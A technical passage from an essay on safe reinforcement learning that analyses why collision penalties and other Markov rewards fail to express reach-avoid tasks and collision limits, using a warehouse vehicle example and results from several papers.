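A warehouse manager might prefer a parked vehicle to one that hits someone on one trip in twenty, but here the vehicle parks because of a penalty that the designer may have chosen for a different room. With γ = 1 the vehicle would still park at any penalty above 19, so discounting is not the cause.

### Two rooms in one warehouse

A penalty that secures the long route at p = 0.1% is far above the one that stops the vehicle at p = 5%. We can put both situations into one environment. Each run starts with equal probability in a hall, which has both routes and a 0.1% risk on the short one, or in a corridor, where the only route has a 5% risk. The state shows which room the vehicle is in, so one policy can act differently in the two rooms. The best policy goes in the corridor and takes the long route in the hall, and it succeeds in 97.5% of runs. No penalty makes it optimal:

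| Collision penalty | In the corridor | In the hall | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | goes | short route | 97.45% |
| 18 to 172 | parks | short route | 49.95% |
| Above 172 | parks | long route | 50% |

In this example a low penalty does little harm, lowering the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose the corridor has a risk of 50%, the short route in the hall has a risk of 30%, and the long route takes 100 extra steps. The vehicle enters the corridor only if C is below 0.95, and it takes the long route in the hall only if C is above 1.06. The best policy succeeds in 75% of runs, but no single penalty achieves more than 60%.

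In general, if the corridor has risk q and the detour in the hall takes N extra steps, no penalty works for both rooms when

$$p < q\,(1-\gamma^{N})$$

Adding a step cost c doesn't help. By the algebra used earlier for discounted rewards, it has the same effect at γ = 0.99 as raising the goal bonus to R + 99c, reducing the collision penalty to C − 99c and lowering every return by 99c. The new penalty would still have to be more than 172 times the new bonus for the hall and less than 18 times the new bonus for the corridor.

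Raising γ helps. At γ = 0.999, a penalty between 18.7 and 18.9 works in both rooms of the first example, although a slightly smaller risk in the hall would leave no penalty that works in both. At γ = 1, no penalty is needed, as the exact reward described earlier shows. A designer could also keep γ = 0.99 and set a different penalty for each room, but that requires knowing the risks in advance.

### Theorems for deterministic environments

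Some theorems seem to contradict these examples because they guarantee that a large enough penalty is sufficient, but the best-known of them assume there is no randomness.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study an agent that must never enter a set of failure states. In some other states failure is already inevitable, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake. They assume that from any such state, failure follows within at most $T_f$ steps. They then prove that every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can if the penalty exceeds

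$$C^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\,r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{leave}} - r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\text{low}}\right]$$

Here $r_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward in a state from which failure is inevitable, $r_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leads to such a state, and $r_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that keeps the agent safe. $V_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any state where safety is possible. The formula compares the most an agent could gain by failing with the least it could get by staying safe. Raising the penalty above the threshold doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the optimal policy never incurs it.

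The threshold can still be large, because a short-sighted agent discounts a failure that comes late. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end of a shelf, but gains 1 point per second while falling off. With their default settings, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall takes one second and about 295 if it takes five.

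The collision penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. In a satellite example with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere. When the satellite instead got the reward for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. With deductions for high speed and thruster use, it had to be at least 136.

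Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simpler bound. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C on every step forever. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and from any state where a violation is inevitable, it comes within H steps. An unsafe action can then return at most H steps of the highest reward followed by endless penalties. A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, so the best return after it is at least that of endless lowest rewards. If we multiply both returns by 1 − γ, the condition for the safe action to be better is

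$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. A designer can calculate this without a map of the environment, although H depends on the dynamics. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps needed to brake to a stop.

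Recent work still uses this kind of bound. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts it to learning from recorded data, and *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the penalty in a similar way for self-driving cars. Both assume that an unsafe move always leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. That assumption does not hold for the crossing in the hall, where the vehicle crosses safely 99.9% of the time even after choosing the short route.

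### What changes when chance plays a part

In a deterministic environment, a policy that chooses one fixed action in each state either always collides from a given start or never does. Switching from a policy that collides to one that doesn't therefore avoids the whole discounted penalty in every run. By contrast, when the vehicle in the hall switches to the long route, it avoids the penalty in only one run out of a thousand. A finite environment has finitely many such policies, so where a risk-free route to the goal exists, some finite penalty is enough to rule out the risky ones. But because the collision probability p can be arbitrarily small, no penalty is large enough for every environment.

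Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems in which an agent can still avoid failure with certainty. They expect penalties to harm performance where it can't, as in the corridor. They also show that a penalty is a poor way to enforce a nonzero risk limit, partly because the best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to chance in an appendix, but it doesn't work as written. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the agent will later fail with probability at least p whatever it does, and they assume that after such an action, the chance of failing within H steps is at least q. Their condition for choosing a safer action rearranges to

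$$C\,(q\gamma^{H} - p) > r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H}) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}$$

They then divide by the bracket on the left to get a lower bound on C. But they also note that q can't exceed p, so the bracket is negative when γ is below 1. If all rewards are between 0 and some positive maximum, the right-hand side is positive, and no positive penalty satisfies the inequality. This happens because an action they count as safe may still fail with a probability just below p, so the penalty lowers the guaranteed return of both the safe and the unsafe action.

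### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* tackles chance directly with a formula that takes the size and randomness of the environment into account. It assumes that γ = 1, that a collision ends the run, and that an agent which never finishes accumulates unlimited costs. This rules out harmless parking. The formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish.
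- The controllability κ compares two policies by the largest difference, over all starting states, in their chances of ending safely. It is the smallest such value for any two different policies.

If the rewards for ordinary steps lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the Minmax penalty, expressed as a reward for entering an unsafe state, is

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}$$

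In the simplest case, where $R_{\min}<0<R_{\max}$, two policies' expected returns without the collision penalty can differ by at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$. If the more dangerous policy collides more often by at least κ, a penalty larger than that bound divided by κ outweighs anything it could gain. The first half of the theorem states that any collision reward below $\bar R$ makes the optimal policy as safe as possible.

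The second half, that any reward above $\bar R$ makes the optimal policy unsafe, is too strong. In the earlier example with γ = 1, a goal bonus of 10 and a step cost of 0.1, suppose the short route has a 1% collision risk. The ordinary rewards have a range of 10, the diameter is 30 and the controllability is 0.01, so the Minmax penalty is 30,000. The vehicle takes the long route once the collision penalty exceeds about 190, so the optimal policy is safe with a penalty of 1,000, even though the resulting reward is well above $\bar R$.

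If both routes took 10 steps, the vehicle would need no collision penalty, because the risky route would save no time and would sometimes miss the goal bonus. The formula would still give a penalty of 10,000. But the formula is exact in one of the researchers' examples, a deterministic chain of four states in which the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent avoids the unsafe state if the penalty for entering it is more than 2, and the Minmax penalty is also 2.

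The definition of controllability also causes a problem when two different policies are equally safe from every state, because κ is then zero and the formula divides by zero. Two collision-free routes to the dock would be enough. It also happens in a random version of the four-state chain, where the choice of action in one state has no effect. The researchers avoid the problem there by counting only two "relevant" policies. A natural repair is to use the smallest nonzero difference in safety, which still supports the argument for the first half.

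A 2024 poster on *ROSARL* replaces the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. It also states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

Because D and κ are hard to measure, *ROSARL* uses a simpler rule in practice. The agent records the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as its collision penalty. This amounts to setting κ = 1, as in a deterministic environment. *ROSARL* argues that in a random environment, accidents will lower the estimated values, which gradually raises the penalty.

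The researchers tested the rule in 2023 in Lava Gridworld, a small grid where the agent starts next to lava and must get around a wall to reach a goal. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and in the main version a random action replaces its chosen one 25% of the time. The experiment had 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each. With fixed collision rewards between −5 and 0, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The researchers also compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The learned penalty grew as the randomness increased, but the agent also failed more often, because even a cautious agent can slip into the lava beside its starting point.

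A harder test used the version of PointGoal1 in which the first collision ends the run. It compared trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm, with TRPO using the learned penalty and with two methods that set a limit of zero on collision costs. Each method had 10 training runs, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return, while the other three methods earned high returns but often collided. This is good evidence that the collision reward of −1 in ordinary TRPO was too weak. It is weaker evidence for the rule itself, because the comparison didn't include a larger fixed penalty.

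In a simpler task with one large pillar, the slip probability had little effect on failures. In the original PointGoal1, where runs continue after a collision, the agent with the learned penalty was still safer than the others during training, but it struggled to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same kind of rule as a general method that adds no settings to tune. The paper reports that the method learns safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

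The two routes show that the rule can set too small a penalty. With a goal bonus of 10 and a 1% risk, accurate state values range from 0 after the run has ended to about 10 just before the dock. The rule therefore sets a penalty of about 10, but the vehicle needs a penalty of about 190 to prefer the long route. Occasional collisions don't correct this, because the vehicle will probably succeed even from the state just before the crossing, so that state's value remains positive. With a penalty of 10, the vehicle takes the short route at any risk below about 10%.

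### How large penalties slow learning

Choosing an enormous collision penalty to guard against small risks makes learning harder, as well as stopping the vehicle in the corridor.

In the hall, an agent that takes the short route 100 times has a 90% chance of never colliding. Until it collides, the size of the penalty makes no difference to what it learns. With a penalty of 172, a collision gives a return of about −164. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new return, one collision lowers its estimate for the short route from 0.90 to about −15.6. It would then take 44 trips without a collision for that estimate to rise above the long route's again. The agent's preference therefore depends heavily on when it last collided.

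In the corridor, a beginner may stop driving before it has learned how, because it gets no more practice once it parks. A competent driver with a 5% collision risk does better by driving as long as the penalty is below 18, but a beginner that collides on half of its attempts does better by parking if the penalty is above 0.95. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example of a robot that has to get around a pond but stays so far from the water that it never reaches its goal.

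Experiments show both effects. When Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots with different fixed penalties, larger penalties led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower gains in reward. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for breaking rules that software can check. In an extreme case, training with a penalty and no reward for completing the task reduced task success to zero in every repetition, while agents trained without a penalty continued to improve.

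Researchers still disagree widely about what fixed penalty is reasonable, or prefer not to choose one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 as its low and high baselines. For a simulated quadrotor, the penalized agent started from a policy that could already follow a path, because it might otherwise have explored poorly.

A small penalty can also fail completely. In Hao's preliminary tests with the Panda arm, collisions ended the run, and without an extra term for nearness to a pillar, the arm ended up colliding in 100% of training runs. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. One possible reason is that the reward is negative on most steps, so taking the 0.2 penalty once and ending the run may lose less reward than continuing, as colliding did for Weihing and Eivazi's arm.

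The learning algorithm can also weaken the guarantee for deterministic environments. Many popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, add a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, so their optimal policies give every action some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then reproduces the safe policy exactly, because unsafe actions keep a small probability. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, however, the most likely action in each state is the same as under a strict ban on failure. An engineer can therefore train with the bonus and always use the most likely action afterwards. In the paper's tests, a larger bonus kept the agent farther from a cliff edge, but the agent took longer to reach its target.

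### Adjusting the weight to meet a risk limit

An early alternative was to let the algorithm search for the weight. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that a large negative reward for failure leaves the designer not knowing how likely failure is. They also think it inappropriate to put a plant explosion that could kill people on the same scale as the plant's output. Their user instead sets a limit ω on the probability of failure, and the agent maximizes

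$$\xi V - \rho$$

where V is the ordinary expected return, ρ is the probability of failure and ξ is a weight. The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, so at first the agent only minimizes risk. This also shows whether any policy can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω, and keeps the last policy that met the limit. If the return and the risk have the same discount factor, the weight ξ is equivalent to a failure penalty of 1/ξ. In effect, the search starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it.

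Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method on a six-by-six grid with failure states along two edges. One goal was next to these edges and the other was in the far corner. The agent got 1 for reaching either goal, the discount factor γ was 0.9, and each move went in a wrong direction with probability 21%. The limit on the risk of reaching a failure state was 13%. The policy with the lowest risk had an average return of 0.442. The policy with the highest return reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two more starting states than the lowest-risk policy did. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, with a policy between the two. They also applied the method to a chemical feed tank with random inflows.

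This is a good answer if the designer wants to keep risk below a threshold. With a limit of 6% in each room of the warehouse, the search would end with a policy that goes in the corridor and takes the short route in the hall. Both choices meet the limit. But the search only compares policies that are optimal for some single weight, and the policy with the highest reach-avoid probability in the two rooms isn't one of them.

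Many later methods, known as Lagrangian methods, adjust the penalty during training, raising it while collisions exceed a limit and lowering it when they fall below. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes them as prone to oscillation and very sensitive to their settings. The two rooms show one way the oscillation can happen. Suppose the limit is collisions in 2.52% of runs. With a penalty just below 18, the vehicle collides in 2.55% of runs, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Just above 18, the vehicle parks in the corridor and collides in only 0.05%, so the algorithm lowers it again. The policy that goes ahead in the corridor and takes the long route in the hall would meet the limit, with collisions in 2.5% of runs, but the algorithm never settles on it because no penalty makes it optimal.

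The same paper proposes a smoother penalty term that gives the agent a small incentive while it is within its limit and penalizes it as it exceeds the limit. The incentive levels off, so the agent gains little from being extremely cautious. But this method is guaranteed to give the same solution as the original constrained problem only if the penalty factor is at least as large as the best Lagrangian weight, which depends on the environment and which the designer doesn't know in advance.

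Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalize only runs that exceed the limit. A high enough penalty then always produces a policy that meets the limit, if one exists. A vehicle that stays parked also meets this limit, as it would any collision limit.

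## Which versions of the task a Markov reward can express

The failures of a collision penalty don't rule out a better Markov reward. Whether one exists depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better, so a reward has meaning only through how it ranks policies. A designer might want that ranking to put one good policy on top, to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, or to match the task's ordering of every pair of policies. For some versions of the reach-avoid task, a Markov reward can meet the weaker requirements but not the stronger ones.

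### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who only receives rewards. Alice can state her task as:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an order over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an order over runs of a fixed length, for example with safe arrivals in under 30 steps at the top.

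A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the start state, or the returns of individual runs, agree with the task. Abel and colleagues consider only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and they treat γ as part of the environment.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a strict and a loose criterion for expressing a set of acceptable policies. The strict criterion requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be suboptimal. The loose one allows acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

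Their smallest example of the difference has two states with two actions in each, which makes four policies. All are acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. A warehouse problem has the same structure if the vehicle passes two crossings in a row. At each one it can go around safely or take a shortcut with a 1% risk of collision, and the designer accepts any policy that collides in at most 1.5% of runs. Policies with one shortcut or none are acceptable, but taking both shortcuts leads to a collision in 1.99% of runs.

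No Markov reward expresses this set under the strict criterion. If going around twice is as good as going around and then taking the shortcut, both actions must be optimal at the second crossing and, by the same reasoning, at the first. A policy that takes both shortcuts then uses an optimal action in each state, so it is optimal too. The reward for the second shortcut can't depend on whether the vehicle took the first, because the state doesn't record what the vehicle did earlier. Adding that record to the state would solve the problem, as recording past collisions did.

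The loose criterion is easy to meet with the exact undiscounted reward, which gives returns of 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9801 and so ranks the three acceptable policies above the fourth. This works for any threshold on the reach-avoid probability, because the threshold only determines how far down the ranking policies are still acceptable. However, an agent that maximizes this reward never takes a shortcut, even though the designer was willing to accept some risk.

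Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task has cases that no Markov reward can express. One proof uses the same two states but accepts only the policies that take each action exactly once. The agent visits one state and then the other, choosing action 1 or 2 in each. The runs (1, 2) and (2, 1) together contain the same four rewards as (1, 1) and (2, 2) together. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the first two runs can't both have higher returns than the other two. Choosing a different γ or different transition probabilities doesn't help. Markov rewards also can't express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

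The 2021 proof shows only that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a set, but an environment with a single state is a counterexample.

### Testing whether a reward exists

In a known finite environment, a computer can decide whether a reward exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is then

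$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The visit counts are known, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues collect these inequalities into a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

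The program only has to compare a set of acceptable policies with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any series of one-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one has to pass through this group, so if every policy in the group is worse than the acceptable policies, all other unacceptable policies are too.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, which includes the list of policies. A warehouse with 50 states and two actions per state has about 10¹⁵ policies, and a large share of them could meet a given threshold. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities, and could use them to compute a good policy without any learning. If the rewards can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for policy orders becomes NP-hard.

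The test also works for a finite list of environments that share the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. The hall and corridor example showed this pattern for collision penalties, and the theorem covers every Markov reward.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. The loose criterion was easier to meet than the strict one, and sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. Random sets are not typical of what designers want, so we can't infer from these results how often real tasks are inexpressible.

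Their second experiment is close to a reach-avoid task. An agent crosses a four-by-three grid that contains a goal and a fire, both of which end the run. With probability 0.35 it slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. Abel and colleagues specified two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Moving along the fire risks slipping into it, so next to the fire these policies choose a direction from which no slip leads into it and wait for a slip to move the agent on. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when it used a reward from the linear program. With the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from the acceptable ones, on average over 50 runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual reward, because the linear program derived its reward from the acceptable policies.

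### One optimal policy or the whole order

For any policy that chooses one fixed action in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) construct this reward in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* by giving the agent 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This works for every environment and every γ below 1, so a Markov reward can express any reach-avoid task whose best policy is of this kind, in the weak sense of making that policy optimal.

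To write such a reward, the designer must already know the best policy. The reward is also a poor guide for an agent that hasn't found that policy yet. A vehicle loses 2 for pausing twice in a safe place but only 1 for a single wrong turn into a person. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to rank all policies as the task does, including policies that choose actions at random. In a complex environment the agent will probably never find the best policy, so what it learns depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

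*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to defining a goal by a policy. Such a definition leaves the agent with almost nothing to work out, because it only has to carry out the policy.

### Why only weighted sums work

Designers often begin with several separate objectives, such as few collisions and fast deliveries. Suppose each objective i has its own Markov reward, with expected discounted return J₁, J₂ and so on up to Jₖ, and some rule ranks policies using only these k numbers. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 is that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, with expected return

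$$J(\pi) = w_1J_1(\pi) + w_2J_2(\pi) + \dots + w_kJ_k(\pi)$$

The argument again uses the visit counts ρ. If a policy gives every action positive probability, small changes to those probabilities can shift ρ slightly in any direction that the dynamics allow. A shift that leaves J₁ to Jₖ unchanged also leaves the policy's rank unchanged, so it can't change the return of the single reward. Because that return is also linear in ρ, it must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ plus a constant.

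"Avoid failure first, then be fast" is a lexicographic order, in which speed only matters between policies that are equally good at avoiding failure. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward gives this ranking unless the objectives are redundant, for example because they rank all policies in the same way or in exactly opposite ways. If speed has any weight in the reward, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety, but without that weight the reward can't break ties between equally safe policies.

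In this example, the short route to the dock has a 5% collision risk, and a third, scenic route takes 130 steps and is completely safe. The reward is a bonus of 1 at the goal minus 0.0001 per step, with no discount. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count a crashed run as 10 steps, the same as a successful trip on the short route.

| Policy | Collisions | Average steps | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
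| Long route | 0% | 30 | 0.9970 |
| Short route on one trip in five, otherwise long | 1% | 26 | 0.9874 |
| Scenic route | 0% | 130 | 0.9870 |
| Short route | 5% | 10 | 0.9490 |

The reward ranks the three pure routes correctly, with the fast safe route first, the slow but safe scenic route second and the risky route last. But it ranks the mixture, which hits someone on 1% of trips, above the scenic route, which never does. A smaller step penalty lowers the maximum risk at which a mixture still outranks the scenic route, but never to zero.

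Abel and colleagues would count this reward as a success if the three pure routes were the only fixed policies. In any finite environment with a time limit, a small enough step penalty puts all the fixed policies in lexicographic order. This works because there are finitely many of them, so their success probabilities have a smallest nonzero gap. The designer has to know roughly how small that gap is to set the penalty, and choosing a discount factor close enough to 1 presents the same difficulty.

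Skalse and Abate's second relevant result concerns a rule that maximizes the first objective until it reaches a threshold, then ranks policies by the second. Pan and colleagues handle thresholds this way, with reach-avoid probability as the first objective and cost as the second, including when no policy meets the threshold. No Markov reward expresses the rule, again apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The rule ranks policies only by success below the threshold and only by cost above it, but a weighted sum has the same weights on both sides. The same applies to a limit δ on collisions.

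A designer might care only about whether a policy meets the threshold, so that all acceptable policies tie and all unacceptable ones tie. A Markov reward can't express this complete order either, because the order requires expected return to jump at the threshold, and expected return changes only gradually as a policy gradually changes from safe to risky.

These theorems don't contradict the exact reward for the reach-avoid probability, because they concern ways of combining several objectives and the reach-avoid probability is a single objective. They also assume that all the returns share one discount factor below 1 in one fixed environment, while the exact reward uses γ = 1. If the task has a deadline and the state includes the time, a discounted reward can also be exact. A reward of γ^(−T) for reaching the goal on step T cancels the discount, so every success still has a return of 1.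 The theorems then apply to the true probabilities, and they still rule out a single reward for "avoid failure first, then be fast" or "be fast, with at most 1% collisions".

### A collision limit that no price can produce

A designer with a 1% collision limit might not care how all the policies rank and only want the fastest acceptable one. A Markov reward cannot express even that goal here. Suppose the short route again has a 5% risk and the vehicle takes it on a share q of its trips. The vehicle collides on 0.05q of its trips and needs 30 − 20q steps on average. The limit allows q up to 20%, so the fastest acceptable policy takes the short route on one trip in five and averages 26 steps.

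Now put a price on collisions, measured in steps, and let the vehicle minimize the total:

$$30 - 20q + 0.05q \times \text{price}$$

The total is a straight line in q, which slopes down for a price below 400 and up for a price above 400.

| Price of a collision | Always short | Short on one trip in five | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | **20** | 28 | 30 |
| 400 steps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
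| 600 steps | 40 | 32 | **30** |

If the collision penalty is anything other than 400, the vehicle takes a single route every time. At 400, all mixtures of the routes have the same expected reward, including the policy that always takes the short route and collides five times as often as the limit allows. The correct penalty therefore doesn't determine which policy the agent should choose.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) shows that this also happens when an agent has to divide its time among several places. The agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem.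 Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that chooses one fixed action in each state, while a problem with a constraint may have only random solutions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of the constrained problem are always optimal for the correct weights, called Lagrange multipliers. When those solutions are all random, some fixed policy is also optimal for the same weights, so the weights can only produce a tie between that policy and the solutions.

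In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the correct multipliers, add up the rewards and solve the resulting problem. They note an exception for extreme limits, where one reward dominates. For example, if the limit on collisions were zero, the vehicle would always take the long route, and any collision penalty above 400 would make it do so.

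The fallacy also affects methods that adjust the weights during training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker kept switching between walking normally and lying on the ground. Standard methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies tried during training approaches a solution, but engineers usually deploy the last one. *ReLOAD* makes the last policy converge as well by updating both the policy and the weights with twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

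### Carrying the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and put it to use. They add the multiplier to the state and train one policy that knows the best action at every price in some range. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, since the price is fixed during each training run. When the agent is in use, a simple rule adjusts the price. For the vehicle, the rule after each trip could be

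$$\text{price} \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \text{price} + \eta\,(\text{collision} - 0.01)\}$$

where "collision" is 1 if the vehicle hit someone on that trip and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 100, a collision raises the price by 99 steps and a trip without one lowers it by 1. When the price is below 400, the vehicle takes the short route and the price rises by 4 per trip on average. Above 400, it takes the long route and the price falls by 1 per trip. The two changes balance if the vehicle takes the short route on one trip in five, so it meets the limit in the long run.

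Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, the long-run averages satisfy them all with probability 1. The long-run reward is also close to the best possible, and the gap shrinks as η shrinks. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs met all four requirements.

The guarantee covers long-run averages, not individual trips. If the multiplier starts at zero, the vehicle takes the short route for roughly its first 100 trips and hits about five people before the multiplier reaches 400. After that, it is careful only while recent collisions keep the multiplier high. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements, which is harmless when the requirement is to monitor two regions but not when the agent has to hurt someone before it changes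 its behavior.

A designer who wants the 20% mixture could avoid this by having the vehicle draw a random number at the start of each trip, but would have to know the risk in advance. The mixture is also open to criticism. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that limits on average cost allow policies that are catastrophic on a few runs and too cautious on the rest. They propose penalizing only the cost above a budget and including the cost so far in the state, which reduces the number of runs with very high costs. This helps when a run can have many collisions, but not when the first collision ends the run. The cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, so penalizing large costs more heavily only changes the size of the penalty for a collision.

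### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues approach the question from the designer's preferences. They want to find out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They start with preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that can occur, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if these satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of utility theory by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

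- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, though the result may be indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and some third option C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, as in Knox and colleagues' argument about fast and slow successes.

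The fifth axiom, which the paper introduces, concerns time. If the same step t comes before two possible futures, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. It may weaken the preference or remove it, but it can't reverse it. The value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The task of taking exactly one of two shortcuts violates this axiom, because the first choice reverses the preference about the second.

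The reach-avoid probability passes all five. We can check this by writing down r and γ directly, since the theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step:

| Step | r(t) | γ(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the goal region | 1 | 0 |
| Enters the forbidden region | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 1 |

A history then has value 1 if the agent reaches the goal before any collision and 0 otherwise. The zeros in the last column have the same effect as ending the run. The table uses only the labels "goal" and "forbidden", so it works in every environment.

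Collision limits violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems with an abstract four-history example, in reply to Szepesvári's argument that such problems challenge the reward hypothesis. The two routes are another example. With a limit of 1%, the long route is better than the short one, which exceeds the limit. But suppose two mixtures both take the long route on four trips out of five, and on the fifth the first takes the long route and the second takes the short one. Both mixtures are within the limit and the second is faster, so the preference reverses.

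Bowling and colleagues therefore conclude that constrained problems don't always count as goals in their sense, and aren't a counterexample to the hypothesis when its conditions hold. How convincing this is depends on the purpose of the limit. The vehicle exposes a person at the crossing on the fifth trip to a 5% risk that the designer would have rejected for that trip alone. Safe trips on other days don't help that person, and independence explains what is wrong with the policy. But an insurer or regulator who limits the total number of accidents per year cares about the other trips too. Such limits are common, so it seems better to say a Markov reward can't express them than to say they aren't goals.

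### Rewards with an order of priority

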